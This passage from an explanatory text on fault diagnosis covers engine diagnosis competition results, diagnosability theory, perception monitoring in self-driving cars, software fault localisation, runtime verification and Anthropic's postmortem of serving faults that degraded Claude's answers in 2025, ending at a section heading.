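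The control engineers' approach has a practical advantage for cars because they can prepare the table at the design stage, so the engine's computer only has to calculate the residuals and look up the pattern. They have also worked more on noise than AI researchers have. Bregon points out in *Consistency-Based Diagnosis* that AI researchers have generally assumed that reliable detection is already available.

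### Learning from a few drives

The Warsaw entry's author, Anna Sztyber-Betley, first fitted residuals to data from the fault-free engine and used the benchmark's equations to predict which faults would trigger them. The attempt failed. One method gave several different answers for the same measurements, and another predicted that every fault would affect every residual. Sztyber-Betley attributes this to the engine's feedback loops and the close connections between its parts.

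A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it does not need a table. It can also use the size of each residual and how the residuals vary together. Coursey and colleagues found that a neural network trained on their residuals distinguished the faults better than thresholds or a cumulative-sum test.

However, learned diagnosis still has the weaknesses described in the first section. Examples of faults are scarce, and some faults have none. Lundgren and Jung (2020) add in *Data-Driven Fault Diagnosis Analysis and Open-Set Classification of Time-Series Data* that small faults of different kinds can look alike. Pill and colleagues note that companies also keep much of their data confidential.

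The 2024 results show these problems. The supplied recordings included manifold pressure sensors that read too low, but none that read too high. The Warsaw classifier worked on other low readings but performed badly on high ones, because it had learnt from the signs of the residuals, which reverse when the error changes direction. A signature table that records only whether a residual has triggered does not have this weakness.

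Another entry came from the German research institute Fraunhofer IEM and the University of Victoria in Canada. When a manifold sensor read 15% too high, the program detected a fault in every faulty sample but never identified the sensor as the cause. When the sensor read 10% too high, the program identified it as the cause in 97% of samples. Such erratic results make it hard to predict how the program would handle a new fault.

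Jung and colleagues report these averages for the six entries on the test recordings:

| Entry | Method | False alarms | Detection | True fault ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | Classifiers on learned residuals | 7.8% | 87.3% | 50.1% |
| Bergamo | Shifting coefficients and a signature table | 0.0% | 83.1% | 85.5% |
| Central South University, first team | Comparison with stored signal patterns | 41.6% | 84.5% | 48.8% |
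| Islamic Azad and partners | Learned residuals with fixed thresholds | 0.1% | 97.2% | 68.0% |
| Central South University, second team | Neural network on the signals | 69.5% | 87.4% | 37.2% |
| Fraunhofer IEM and Victoria | Neural networks on the signals | 63.8% | 78.6% | 42.3% |

The last column counts only samples in which the program had correctly detected a fault. The three entries that worked directly on the signals had far more false alarms than the three that first compared signals with one another. Six entries are too few to be sure that this difference in method was the cause, but it is a plausible one. Air temperature and pressure varied between recordings and changed the raw signals even when the engine had no fault, and a good residual accounts for such changes.

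Bergamo also made unusually good use of its data. It trained each detector on the normal behavior of its residual, using the fault-free recording and the recordings of faults that do not affect that residual. The detectors could therefore detect faults of sizes that were absent from the training data.

Entrants' own tests had given inflated results. The second Central South team tested its network on samples held back from the supplied recordings, and its isolation accuracy ranged from 80% to more than 99% across the four faults. On the new recordings, it ranked the true fault first only 37% of the time. Samples from the same drive share the same weather, fault size and engine behaviour, so holding some of them back is a weak test of how a program will do on another day.

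All six programs could also answer "unknown fault", which is better than sending a mechanic to the wrong part. The Islamic Azad entry usually gave this answer when it could not identify the fault. But the test recordings contained only the four known fault types, so the competition did not show whether any program would recognise a fifth type as unknown.

### A new driving cycle

By 2025, entrants had recordings of all the fault sizes. Coursey and colleagues, at Vanderbilt University, combined learning with the benchmark's equations. They detected faults with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then reconstructs it. They trained it only on data from the fault-free engine, so a poor reconstruction suggested a fault. To isolate the fault, they used structural analysis to choose four sets of related signals, trained a small network to predict one signal in each set from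 the others, and fed the four residuals to a classifier.

On the supplied recordings, the program detected 87% of faulty samples with no false alarms and gave the true fault an average probability of 74%. It performed worst on leaks. For the 6 mm leak, it gave the leak a probability of 35% and an air-flow sensor fault 31%. Bergamo's first three residuals could not separate these two faults.

The organisers then tested the program on a city driving cycle. Detection rose to 100%, but the average false-alarm rate rose to 52.6% and reached 91.3% on the drive without a fault. The autoencoder's training data had no examples of a fault-free engine driven this way, so it classified the new pattern as a fault. The seven-second rule probably increased the false-alarm rate further, because once the program had declared a fault, it kept the alarm on for the rest of the drive.

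The program did better at isolation, assigning the true fault an average probability of 66%, although this test included no leaks. It won with a score of 71.2%, ahead of 60.5% for the runner-up. But a program that raised an alarm on every sample and isolated faults equally well would still have scored 55%.

### From learned symptoms to candidates

Other researchers use machine learning to find the symptoms and logic to diagnose the fault. *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (Ozgunay, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues, 2026) finds the symptoms with a graph neural network, which treats the sensors as points in a network and learns how they influence one another. Each of these influences, such as the effect of cooling-water flow on a reactor's temperature, is a component in the diagnosis.

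Their program, XS2C, works in four steps:

1. From normal data, it learns which sensors' past readings help to predict which other sensors, and draws an arrow for each such influence.
2. It predicts every sensor's next reading. Sensors whose errors most often exceed their thresholds become the symptoms.
3. From each symptom, it follows the arrows backwards until it reaches sensors that behave normally. All the influences along the way form a conflict, and a hitting-set solver turns the conflicts into minimal candidates.
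4. It retrains the network on data from the faulty period and ranks the candidates by how much the strengths of their influences have changed.

The third step assumes a form of exoneration, because it rules out a fault in any influence between two sensors that both behave normally. It also relies on the learned arrows, so if the program has missed a real influence, no candidate can include it.

Ozgunay and colleagues tested detection on 20 simulated faults in a chemical plant. They used the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect detection and falls with missed faults and false alarms. XS2C averaged 0.70, against 0.62 for the best of three other graph-network methods. On three of the subtler faults, it scored only about 0.15, and none of the other methods scored above 0.18. On data from a small water-treatment plant, it scored 0.88, against 0.87 for the two best alternatives.

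There is less evidence for its diagnoses, which were tested in three case studies with known faults. When a cooling-water valve stuck in the simulated plant, the top candidate was the influence of cooling-water flow on reactor temperature, which points directly to the valve. When an attacker kept a valve closed in the water-treatment plant, the top candidate contained three influences, and the one that had changed most linked a pump and a pressure sensor in the same stage of the plant. An engineer would know where to look but would still have to find the valve.

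XS2C also assumes that every sensor works and that only the process can be faulty. Three of the four faults in the Linköping engine are sensor faults, so the program would need changes before it could diagnose them. Ozgunay and colleagues plan to relax this assumption.

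## Perception in self-driving cars: when faults can be told apart

The Bergamo team had to add a fourth residual to distinguish a leak in the Volvo engine from a biased air-flow sensor. Engineers prefer to find faults that look alike before a system goes into service, so they check its diagnosability, which is whether the available observations could always be used to identify the failed part.

A self-driving car's perception software turns sensor data into a list of nearby vehicles, people and obstacles. There is no correct list on board to check this against, so the software can only compare its own parts with one another to find faults.

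### Faults hidden in a sequence of events

Meera Sampath and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave the standard definition of diagnosability in 1995. It applies to systems that move between a finite number of states as events occur. A log records some of these events but not the faults. *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) traces the work partly to heating and ventilation systems, which have few sensors and hard-to-reach components. The method was meant for sudden faults, such as a valve sticking open, not for slow drift.

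A fault f is diagnosable if there is a number n for which the following holds:

> For every history s that ends in f, and every continuation t of at least n events, every possible history that produces the same log as s followed by t also contains f.

In other words, n events after the fault, no fault-free explanation fits the log. The same n must work every time the fault occurs, so it is not enough for the fault to become detectable eventually.

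*Diagnosis* (2009), software documentation from the German university FAU, gives a small example. A machine logs "start" when it begins work on a part and "finish" when it is done. A fault can make it log "finish" while it is still working. After "start, finish", the machine may be idle and fault-free, or faulty and still busy. If it is still busy, it eventually finishes the part and logs "finish" again. A fault-free machine never logs "finish" twice in a row, so the fault is diagnosable.

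Now suppose the false signal also makes the machine eject the half-worked part and go idle. The log then shows "start, finish, start, finish" whether or not the fault has occurred, so even a longer log can't reveal it. A sensor that checks each ejected part would make the fault diagnosable again.

Diagnosability can therefore guide the choice of sensors. The heating system in the 1995 work had a flow sensor and a pump-pressure sensor. With only the flow sensor, a valve stuck closed would look the same as a dead pump, since no water flows in either case. The pressure reading distinguishes the two faults, because a working pump still builds pressure against a closed valve.

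### What the check costs

Sampath and colleagues checked diagnosability by building a diagnoser, a program that tracks every state the system could be in and whether the fault could have occurred. The fault is not diagnosable if the diagnoser can stay in a loop forever without determining whether the fault occurred, and both a faulty and a fault-free history fit that loop. The diagnoser can be very large. For a system with 20 states, it works with sets drawn from 40 combinations of state and fault status, and there are about a trillion such sets.

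Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2001), in *A polynomial algorithm for testing diagnosability of discrete-event systems*, found a method that needs less computation, as did Yoo and Lafortune independently. It runs two copies of the system description side by side. The fault occurs in only one copy, and both must produce the same log. If the faulty copy can run forever under this restriction, the fault is not diagnosable. With 20 states, there are at most 800 pairs to examine. Rintanen and Grastien, in *Diagnosability Testing with Satisfiability Algorithms*, translate the two-copy check into a problem for the SAT solvers that also diagnose circuits.

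The check becomes harder when several monitors each see only some of the events. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, describes a version of diagnosability in which at least one monitor must reach the correct diagnosis. Zhang (2026), in *A remark on diagnosability verification*, shows that checking this property is PSPACE-hard. A polynomial-time method is therefore unlikely to exist, although an algorithm from 2011 was supposed to be one.

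### Why two disagreeing units are not enough

All these methods need a finite list of states and events, and nobody can write one for a city street. Perception researchers have instead adopted an older theory about computers whose processors test one another.

In *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (1966), Preparata, Metze and Chien assume that a working unit always tests others correctly, while a faulty unit may report anything. They prove that identifying up to t faulty units from one round of tests requires at least 2t + 1 units in total.

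To see why 2t units are too few, suppose they are divided into halves of t units each, and every unit reports that its own half is sound and the other half is faulty. The reports would be identical whichever half was faulty.

With t = 1, each half is a single unit. If A reports that B is faulty and B reports that A is faulty, the reports don't show which is right. Adding a third unit, C, makes it possible to tell. Suppose B and C report each other as sound and both report A as faulty. If A were sound, B and C would both be faulty, but only one fault is allowed, so A must be the faulty unit.

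Diagnosis depends on how the tests are arranged as well as on the number of units. If up to t units may be faulty, each unit must be tested by at least t others. Preparata and colleagues show this with five units in a ring, each testing the next. Five units are enough in principle to identify two faults, but in the ring each unit has only one tester. If units 1 and 2 are both faulty, unit 1 may wrongly pass unit 2, and unit 2 may correctly pass unit 3. Unit 5's test of unit 1 is then the only one that reports a fault, and the same results could occur if only unit 1 were faulty.

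A technician who can replace one faulty unit and test again needs fewer tests. For 14 units with up to six faults, identifying all the faulty units at once takes at least 84 tests. Preparata and colleagues give a design with 24 tests that always identifies at least one faulty unit.

Perception modules can't test each other in this sense, because a camera program can't examine a radar. But a monitor can compare their outputs. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022) also describes this approach for processors.

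### Eighteen comparisons in a simulated car

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, built such a monitor for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They tested it in a simulator, which could supply the true position of every obstacle.

The monitor covered four modules. Three of them detect obstacles, one using a camera, one a radar and one a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The camera and lidar detectors are neural networks, and the radar comes with its own detector. The fourth module, sensor fusion, merges the three lists of obstacles into one.

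Each list can be wrong in three ways. It may omit an obstacle or include one that isn't there, place an obstacle more than 2.5 metres from its true position, or give it the wrong class, such as "car" for a truck. Antonante and colleagues count all of these as faults even when the software runs as programmed. A neural network can run without errors and still give a wrong answer about an unfamiliar scene.

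The four lists form six pairs, and the monitor makes three comparisons for each pair, or 18 in all:

- **Missing or extra obstacles:** the comparison fails if the lists contain different numbers of obstacles in the area that both sensors can see.
- **Position:** it fails if two matching obstacles are at least 2.5 metres apart.
- **Class:** it fails if two matching obstacles have different classes.

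A failed comparison is a symptom. It means at least one of the two lists is wrong, so the two possible faults form a conflict, as A1, M1 and M2 did in the arithmetic circuit.

The researchers put this information into a diagnostic graph. One set of nodes represents the possible faults, and the other represents the information available to the monitor about them. Each comparison has a node linked to the two faults it could reveal. Other nodes hold background knowledge, such as the rule that a module is faulty if its list is wrong. A graph can also span two moments in time, so the monitor can compare a sensor's present list with its previous one, since a real obstacle should not vanish from the middle of the road.

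How many faults the monitor is certain to identify depends on how far its comparisons can be trusted:

| Assumption about each comparison | Faults it can always identify |
|---|---|
| It fails whenever either list is wrong | Up to 5 |
| It fails when one list is wrong, but may pass when both are | Up to 3 |
| It may pass even when only one list is wrong | None |

The real comparisons belong in the last row. If the camera detector misses a pedestrian and reports a phantom car nearby, the number of obstacles stays the same and the comparison passes. The 2t + 1 guarantee assumes that sound units never give a wrong report, which doesn't hold for comparisons like these. They can still be useful, but experiments have to show that they are.

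### From failed comparisons to faults

Antonante and colleagues compared several ways of using the 18 results, including two simple rules. The first rule reports every fault that a failed comparison could indicate. The second ranks the modules by reliability, with radar first, then fusion, lidar and camera, and reports a fault in the lower-ranked module in each failed comparison.

A deterministic program looks for the smallest set of faults that accounts for all the failed comparisons and agrees with the background knowledge. This is the search for a smallest hitting set from Reiter's theory. The program ignores the comparisons that pass, on the assumption that any of them may have passed by mistake.

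A factor graph instead assigns probabilities to the links in the diagnostic graph, and the program searches for the most probable set of faults. The program uses a version of the noisy-or rule from QMR-DT. For each fault, it learns from labelled examples how often the fault makes a comparison fail, and how often the comparison fails without the fault. It can therefore treat a failed comparison as a false alarm. Graph neural networks, the last group, learn to predict the faults directly from the graph.

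The ten scenarios included a pedestrian who steps out from behind a truck, an overturned truck, a cyclist at a junction and two turkeys in the road. The researchers varied the weather and the time of day, and ran the comparisons every 0.3 seconds. This gave 1,650 snapshots, of which they used 165 for the final test. The table gives the share of correct answers for single snapshots:

| Method | Identification: lists | Identification: modules | Detection: lists | Detection: modules |
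|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report every possible fault | 89.1% | 72.1% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Blame the less reliable module | 94.6% | 85.6% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Smallest set of faults | 93.7% | 83.2% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Factor graph | 96.7% | 83.0% | 88.5% | 64.8% |
| Best graph neural network | 96.5% | 82.0% | 89.1% | 64.2% |

Identification here includes isolation, since the program has to give both the location and the kind of fault. The factor graph did best on the lists, and took less than a millisecond per snapshot. But its 96.7% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a program that never reported a fault would have scored 92.6%. The test covered 12 possible list faults in each of 165 snapshots, or 1,980 yes-or-no answers. Of the faults the factor graph reported, 85% were real, and it found 67% of those present, which implies that only 146 of the 1,980 answers should have been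 "yes".

By that standard, the factor graph removed more than half of the errors, while the rule that reports every possible fault did worse than reporting no faults. Ranking modules by reliability worked nearly as well as the learned methods and was the best method for identifying faulty modules. It needs no training, but someone has to know the ranking.

A simple alarm that went off whenever any comparison failed was hard to beat for detection. The factor graph sometimes dismissed a real symptom as a false alarm. This made a difference of only one snapshot in 165 on the lists, but the factor graph failed much more often to report that a module was faulty.

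The test snapshots appear to come from the same ten scenarios as the training data. On the Linköping engine, that kind of test gave inflated results. It also weakens a mathematical guarantee in the paper, which limits the average number of mistakes per snapshot in future use:

expected mistakes ≤ average mistakes in the sample + N × √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

Here N is the number of possible faults, m is the number of snapshots, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. The limit tightens as m grows, but only if the snapshots are independent and come from the same conditions as future driving. Snapshots taken 0.3 seconds apart on a simulated road are neither independent nor typical of real traffic.

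### A deer that two detectors missed

Antonante and colleagues also tested the factor graph on a scenario absent from its training data, in which a deer crosses the road. The radar detected the deer but the camera did not, and the deer was still outside the lidar's field of view. The check comparing the camera with the radar failed, and the monitor correctly reported a fault in the camera's list 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. In ten repetitions under different conditions, the average warning time was 7.5 seconds, with no false alarms.

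Partway through the approach, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The camera and lidar detectors both missed it, so their lists agreed and the monitor reported no fault until the deer came back into the radar's view.

Part of the problem was that the deer was outside the radar's view, so no other sensor could show that the two faulty lists were wrong. A second radar would help, and so would a comparison that includes earlier detections, since an animal that leaves one sensor's view is probably still there. An earlier paper from the project, *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020), proposes that designers assess diagnosability before a car goes on public roads, or choose the design that maximises it.

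The other part of the problem is that two detectors made the same mistake, which more sensors would not fix. Suppose each of two detectors misses 1 obstacle in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss 1 obstacle in 10,000. If half of each detector's misses come from a shared blind spot, both miss about 1 in 200, or 50 times as many.

Learned detectors are likely to share blind spots. Antonante and colleagues give the example of two classifiers that were trained on similar data and assign the same wrong label. Cameras and lidars work on different physical principles, which protects against some shared causes of failure, such as glare, but not against gaps in the training data. If deer are rare in the recordings used to train both networks, both may fail to recognise one. The experiment didn't establish why the two networks missed this deer, and the simulator's images may also have contributed.

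The factor graph worsens the problem because the noisy-or rule treats each fault as a separate chance for the comparison to fail. Suppose a fault in either list makes the comparison fail 90% of the time. If both lists are wrong, the rule gives the comparison only a 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% chance of passing. But if both detectors have missed the same deer and otherwise agree, the comparison is certain to pass. The program therefore treats this agreement as strong evidence against the fault that has occurred. A diagnostic graph can include a link for joint faults, but someone would have to measure how often they happen.

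Shared mistakes can also leave the one correct detector in the minority. If a deer is in view of all three sensors but only the radar detects it, then, leaving fusion aside, the camera and lidar agree with each other and disagree with the radar. The explanation with the fewest faults is that the radar has detected a phantom obstacle. This is consistent with the theorem of Preparata and colleagues, because three units can only settle one fault and here there are two. Shared training makes it less safe to assume that two faults are too improbable to consider. The same risk arises when AI agents built on similar models judge each other's work.

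Sensor fusion makes its list from the other three, so its agreement with them is weak evidence that they are right. Adding the fused list to the vote therefore doesn't correct the imbalance.

Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, studied this problem with real sensors, using weather station networks in Oklahoma and Africa and simulating blocked rain gauges. A blocked gauge reports zero, which is also the most common correct reading, so a monitor has to compare it with its neighbours. Four existing methods worked well when blocked gauges were scattered at random, but performed poorly on large clusters, such as a dust storm might cause. Two new methods, which combined probabilities with consistency-based diagnosis and assessed all the gauges together, did better on clusters. Assessing sensors jointly can therefore identify some faults that pairwise comparison misses,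 provided that enough working sensors remain outside the cluster.

### Evidence that does not depend on disagreement

A monitor can catch a mistake the detectors share only if it has evidence other than their disagreement. One option is to test each network separately for unfamiliar inputs. Antonante and colleagues describe how such a test would fit into their graph. It estimates the network's uncertainty about the current scene and fails if that exceeds a threshold. Because the test concerns only one module, it could also show which of two disagreeing detectors is wrong. The researchers did not include such a test among their 18, and a network that is confidently wrong about a deer would pass it.

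*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a monitor that learns human-readable rules about the conditions in which a perception module cannot be trusted. Engineers can inspect the rules before the car is on the road, and the monitor applies them while the car is driving. It can raise a warning even when the sensors' readings all agree, but it depends on having learnt from conditions similar to the present ones.

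A robot can also act to make a fault easier to find. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) predicts what the perception system would output under each possible fault, and uses the robot's movements to make those predictions differ. If the robot turns its camera, for example, a real obstacle shifts in the image while dirt on the lens stays where it is. GDE also chose measurements to distinguish between possible faults, but a technician had to make them.

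Engineers can look for shared weaknesses before deployment by causing faults on purpose. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) presents FADE, a tool that introduces sensor faults, such as an obstructed lens or a lidar knocked out of alignment, and tests whether the car still drives safely.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) recommends different checks for different faults: comparisons between sensors for calibration faults, separate health indicators for damaged hardware and bad weather, and timestamp checks for software that delivers old or empty images. Once a monitor has found the faulty sensor, the fusion module can give it less weight or ignore it. The paper also notes a shortage of public multi-sensor recordings with labelled faults other than bad weather. This shortage makes it hard to measure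 how often a camera and a lidar fail together on real roads.

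## Computer programs and a language model's servers: finding faults in software

A diagnostic program for a circuit or an engine starts from a description of how the system should behave. A computer program's source code can't reliably provide that description, because it sets out every step the program takes, whether or not its author intended it. Any description derived from the code will repeat the code's mistakes.

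A program's text describes its actual behaviour, so tests have to supply the correct behaviour. Each test pairs an input with the output that the program should produce. *Model-Based Debugging using Multiple Abstract Models* (Mayer and Stumptner, 2003) derives the system description from the program's text and uses the expected results as the observations. This reverses the roles in the arithmetic circuit, where the description gave the correct behaviour and the measurements gave the actual behaviour.

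Their example has three lines:

```
1  r = 3
2  area = r * 3.141
3  circ = 2 * r * 3.141
```

The circumference is right, but the area comes out as 9.423 instead of 28.269 because line 2 does not square the radius. The simplest description of the program records only which lines each result depends on. The area depends on lines 1 and 2, so they form a conflict, and either could be faulty. A description that also includes the values rules out line 1 as the only fault, because r would have to be 9 to make the area right and 3 to keep the circumference right.

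*Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (de Souza, Chaim and Kon, 2016) describes a method by Ehud Shapiro that finds faults by asking the programmer whether each procedure in a run gave the right output for its input. The first procedure with a wrong output is the faulty one. If the run is long, the programmer has to answer many questions and may get some wrong.

Some faults consist of missing code, such as a check for an input that nobody foresaw. In these cases no existing statement is wrong, so a diagnosis can at best point to where the missing code belongs.

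### Counting which tests run each statement

Spectrum-based localisation uses a record of which statements each test runs, called the program's spectrum, and needs no description of the program. The most suspicious statements are those that failing tests run often and passing tests seldom run.

Several formulas turn the counts into a score. Ochiai's, which software researchers borrowed from molecular biology, is one of the most widely used:

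score = f / √(F × (f + p))

Here f is the number of failing tests that run the statement, p is the number of passing tests that run it, and F is the total number of failing tests. A statement scores 1 if every failing test runs it and no passing test does.

Suppose a shop's program should give members a 10% discount but takes off 20%. Two tests fail and three pass:

| Statement | Failing tests that run it | Passing tests that run it | Score |
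|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the member's discount | 2 | 1 | 2 / √(2 × 3) = 0.82 |
| Add the gift-wrapping charge | 1 | 0 | 1 / √(2 × 1) = 0.71 |
| Read the price | 2 | 3 | 2 / √(2 × 5) = 0.63 |

The faulty statement ranks first, even though one passing test runs it. That test passes because the member is collecting a free sample, and 10% and 20% of zero are both zero. Researchers call this coincidental correctness. A passing test lowers a statement's score but does not rule it out, so the formula can still work despite a few such coincidences.

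Two more tests of members collecting free samples would lower the discount statement's score to 0.63 and put the sound gift-wrapping statement in first place. *Kernel-based Detection of Coincidentally Correct Test Cases to Improve Fault Localization Effectiveness* (2018) uses an example with twelve tests, three of them coincidentally correct, to show that the problem affects Ochiai's formula and two others.

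A correct statement can also get a high score by chance. If both failing tests had included gift wrapping, that statement would have scored the maximum of 1. De Souza and colleagues describe a common version of this problem. Error-handling code may run only when something has already gone wrong, so it gets a high score, while a fault in the main part of a program gets a low one because every test runs that part.

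On real faults, the right line often ranks well down the list. *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?* (Smytzek and Zeller, 2026) tested five formulas on 310 bugs from Python projects. With Ochiai's formula, a line that the official fix changed ranked first for 16% of the bugs, in the top five for 41%, and in the top ten for 51%.

This is partly because 72% of the bugs had only one failing test. In such cases, every line the failing test runs scores 1 / √(1 + p), where p is the number of passing tests that also run the line. The formula can therefore rank these lines only by how few passing tests run them, and lines that always run together are tied.

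Smytzek and Zeller tried adding evidence from inside each run, such as the values of variables and the outcomes of conditions. A typical bug had about 62,000 of these details. For each bug, they trained a classifier to find the details that best separated failing runs from passing ones, and gave the corresponding lines more weight. Averaged over the five formulas, this raised the share of bugs with a correct line in first place only from 15.3% to 16.1%, while random weights raised it to 17.3%.

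When only one run fails, many details distinguish it from the passing runs equally well, and some of them are effects of the fault. A ranking program trained on bugs from other projects reached 29.0%, so training on past faults helped with unfamiliar code.

Even a good ranking may not save much time. Smytzek and Zeller cite a 2011 study by Parnin and Orso, which found that a ranked list does not by itself make developers faster. The method's advantage is that it needs only test results and a record of what ran, which is why researchers have also adapted it to traces of AI agents.

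### Finding the fewest statements that must be wrong

Spectrum-based localisation scores each statement separately, so it can't show that several statements must be wrong together. A logical method can do this by treating statements as components and using a solver to look for the smallest set that must be wrong to explain all the failing tests. *Model-Based Debugging of Java Programs* describes an early debugger that turned programs into logical descriptions for this purpose.

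Orvalho and colleagues illustrate their 2025 tool with a C program that should print the largest of three numbers. It has a separate condition for printing each number:

| Condition | Number it prints | When it prints |
|---|---|---|
| A | First | First is less than second, and at least as large as third |
| B | Second | First is greater than second, and second is no larger than third |
| C | Third | Third is smaller than both others |

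For the input 1, 2, 3, the program prints nothing when it should print the third number, so condition C must be wrong. For 6, 2, 1, it prints 1 instead of 6, so A must be wrong too. For −1, 3, 1, it prints nothing when it should print the second number, so B must also be wrong. If the statements that read and print the numbers are correct, the smallest diagnosis contains all three conditions.

The tool reaches this answer in four steps:

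1. It makes a copy of the program for each failing test, sets the copy's input, and requires the expected output.
2. It adds a switch to each statement. When the switch is off, the copy skips the statement, or lets a condition come out either way. All copies share the same switches.
3. CBMC, an existing program checker, translates the copies into one formula of true-or-false variables.
4. A MaxSAT solver satisfies the formula while turning off as few switches as possible.

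The solver could satisfy the tests without locating the faults by turning off the statement that reads the input and then choosing numbers that work. The tool therefore puts a high penalty on turning off input and output statements. An older program, BugAssist, analyses each failing test separately and gives priority to the set of statements that comes up most often. In this example it identifies the input statement and one of the print statements as faulty, and misses all three faulty conditions.

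For circuits, the tool gives each gate a switch and needs no program checker. Programs are more complicated because turning off a condition can change which other statements run. The tool therefore applies a larger penalty for turning off a condition when more code depends on it.

Orvalho and colleagues tested the tool on 1,431 faulty programs that students had written for a C course. Ordinary code checkers found problems in 749 of them, such as variables with no starting value, before the solver was needed. For the other 682, the tool had up to an hour per program and found a valid diagnosis for 70%. HSD, which did better on circuits, found one for 55%, and BugAssist for 39%. A valid diagnosis identifies statements that could be changed to make the failing tests pass, but the student's actual mistake may be elsewhere.

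Even so, when a first-year course used the tool to give hints in 2024, 69% of the students who answered a survey said the hints helped.

This approach is more precise than counting, but harder to apply to large programs. CBMC follows loops for only a limited number of rounds, so it can miss a fault that appears later. Mayer and Stumptner suggest first treating each method (a named block of code) as a single component, and examining its statements only if the diagnosis points to that method. De Kleer and Williams proposed the same remedy for large circuits.

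### Checking a program while it runs

Both approaches start with a failed test. Runtime verification instead detects failures in a system already in use. Engineers write rules that the system must follow, and a monitor checks them as new values arrive. A monitor of this kind could have revealed the executive's deadlock on Deep Space 1.

*A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA* (Hipler, Leucker and Rodler, 2026) shows that a monitor can sometimes reach a verdict with data missing. In its example, each reading of a processor's load is between 0 and 5, and the last three must add up to at most 8. The first reading is missing and the next two are 3 and 4, so the total is between 7 and 12, and the monitor can't determine whether the system has broken the rule. If the next reading is 3, the last three add up to 10, which breaks the rule whatever the missing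 value was.

A broken rule does not show which part is at fault. Hipler and colleagues therefore add Reiter's kind of diagnosis to Lola, a language for writing monitors. Their main example is an alarm system for a room that stores medicines, with two temperature sensors and four components:

- D calculates the difference between the two readings.
- T calculates their average.
- A1 raises an alarm if the difference is at least 1, which suggests that one cooling unit has failed.
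- A2 raises an alarm if the average minus the difference is at least 5, which suggests that the whole room is too warm.

The sensors read 5 and 7. A1 is silent and A2 raises an alarm, but it should be the other way round. The difference is 2, so if D and A1 worked, A1 would raise an alarm. The average minus the difference is 4, so if D, T and A2 worked, A2 would be silent. The conflicts are {D, A1} and {D, T, A2}, and their minimal hitting sets are {D}, {A1, T} and {A1, A2}. A fault in D alone would explain both errors because if D wrongly output 0, both alarms would be responding correctly to their inputs.

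The program can also work out when a component was faulty. This matters for a part that overheats and then recovers, because its wrong output may still affect later calculations. In a version of the alarm system that adds up recent readings, one candidate diagnosis is that D and A1 were faulty at the first reading and that everything has worked since.

Considering more past readings takes more computing. On a circuit with six components, the program needed up to 8.7 seconds per reading when it considered the previous five readings, and up to 136 seconds when it considered the previous twelve. It may miss a fault that began before the readings it considers. Hipler and colleagues list software among the systems their framework could cover, but they tested the framework only on two small circuits.

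### The faults that made Claude's answers worse

A language model also depends on ordinary software, which sends each request to a server and turns the model's calculations into text. In August and September 2025, three faults in this software made some answers worse from Claude, the family of models made by the company Anthropic. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives this timeline:

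| Fault | Began | Versions of Claude affected | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Corrected routing from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Change undone by 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 26 August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Change undone on Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and on Opus 3 on 12 September |

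The routing fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for very long documents. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread work across the servers unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%.

About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. This is much higher than the share of requests affected because each person sends many messages. Some people had repeated trouble because the system tended to send later messages in a conversation to the same server, while others noticed nothing. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected never exceeded 0.18%.

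The corrupted output came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. The wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. An English answer could then contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious errors.

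The bug in the compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, had been dormant for months. In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. In August 2025, they found that the calculations used numbers of different precision and so could rank different tokens as the most probable. They corrected this and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed.

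But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, much as the adder's error hid the multiplier's at output G of the arithmetic circuit. The method gave completely wrong results for some combinations of settings and numbers of simultaneous requests.

### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic normally tests a change on benchmarks, has engineers try it, and releases it to a small group first. These checks did not detect the drop in quality that users were reporting. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad token early in an answer may not spoil the result.

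A small share of bad answers is also hard to detect in a test score. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 questions right. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and all of those answers are wrong, the score falls by about 0.6 percentage points. Chance alone typically moves such a score by about 1.3 points. The test must send its questions through the same routing system as users' requests, or it can't detect the fault. Anthropic has since decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

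Users' complaints were another source of evidence, but a noisy one. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so they had few examples to study.

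### Three faults at once

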